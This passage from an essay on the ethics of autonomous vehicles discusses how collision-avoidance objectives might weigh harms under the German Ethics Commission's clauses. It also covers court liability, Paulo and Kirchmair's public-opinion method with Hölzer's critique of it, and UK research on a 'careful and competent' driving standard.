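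Conduct could also affect w, for example if harm to a pedestrian who crossed on red counted half. The German clauses neither ban this discount nor provide for it. They also don't specify when danger to lives becomes "unavoidable". When a car between a lorry and a cyclist moves away from one, it slightly increases the danger to the other. The clause on traits therefore applies either during most driving or only above some level of risk that the manufacturer has to choose.

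*According to Whose Morals?* (2025), from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, argues that moral preferences can't be translated into a formal specification, because they depend on context and people disagree about them. That claim is too strong, since any planner that adds up harms already contains a formal specification. The harder problem is that several formulas fit the same legal wording. The paper mainly recommends a public framework of principles for judging what driving algorithms do, but this would help only if it were detailed enough to determine which formula to use.

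### Courts

When a statute leaves such gaps, courts fill some of them. Judges are independent of the company, hear both sides and learn what happened. But they act only after someone has been hurt, and only in the cases that people bring. A ruling may also concern only one crash, even though the objective affects every trip the fleet makes.

The Ethics Commission gave another reason why judgments are hard to turn into programs. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable given the circumstances. A programmer who programs a car to make the same choice has months to think and can't use an emergency as an excuse. The commission nevertheless suggested treating collision-avoidance systems like airbags. If an airbag kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonably expected of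 it to minimise the risk.

Compensation can influence the objective more directly. A company that wanted only to minimise its legal costs would weight each harm by its expected payout. In many countries the payout for a death depends partly on the victim's lost earnings, so the car would protect high earners more than other people. Courts designed those awards to compensate families, and using them to guide driving would be very unfair.

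### Paulo and Kirchmair on public opinion

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that "we the people have to decide" whom cars should save. According to Hölzer, they argue that questions of justice on the road need broad public debate, and that a theory meant to guide policy must make sense to the people who will live under it. They adopt a method called *collective reflective equilibrium in practice* rather than asking regulators simply to copy survey results. Under this method, a policy gains support the better it fits both the public's considered preferences and the main moral theories. If the result is unclear, they use human rights to decide.

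In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, for example, 61.1% of people wanted cars to treat all ages equally, which is a majority but hardly a consensus. Ethical theories disagree too. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on age, while a utilitarian might favour the young. Paulo and Kirchmair appeal instead to the human right to equality, which most jurisdictions take to cover age, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

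Hölzer welcomes the public's involvement but thinks the method doesn't explain how to weigh popular preferences against moral theories. Human rights can rule out some policies without identifying the best of those left. They may also add little if the right to equality only restates a moral argument that the method has already counted. Because preferences differ between cultures, manufacturers might need a different version of the car for each country.

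The engineering reply is that the public has been answering the wrong questions. Current cars can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, or always count the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair accept that "regulation needs to talk to code" and that probabilities matter, but they defend thought experiments that leave probabilities out. Hölzer wants policymakers to use studies that reflect what cars can detect and predict, and to decide how much unequal treatment to tolerate when sensors work better for some people than for others. Hölzer also argues for braking by default because of the same doubts about prediction.

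The point about detection hardly weakens Paulo and Kirchmair's advice on age, gender and status, since they want cars to ignore those anyway. It matters more for their rule of saving the greater number. Hölzer also disputes the evidence for that rule. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to save as many lives as possible, while 17.9% chose equal treatment. Based on the study's supplement, Hölzer suspects they reversed the two figures. Even if they did, their rule still has support from Bigman and Gray's first study and from the Moral Machine players who used sliders.

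The British government has asked the public about the standard of driving instead of about victims. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes research in which people had time to learn about the subject and discuss the trade-offs before forming a view. Participants in six workshops moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average. They found the phrase ambiguous but could easily describe what such a driver does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions. Cars make those decisions on every trip, and people can judge them without imagining that the car knows exactly who will die.
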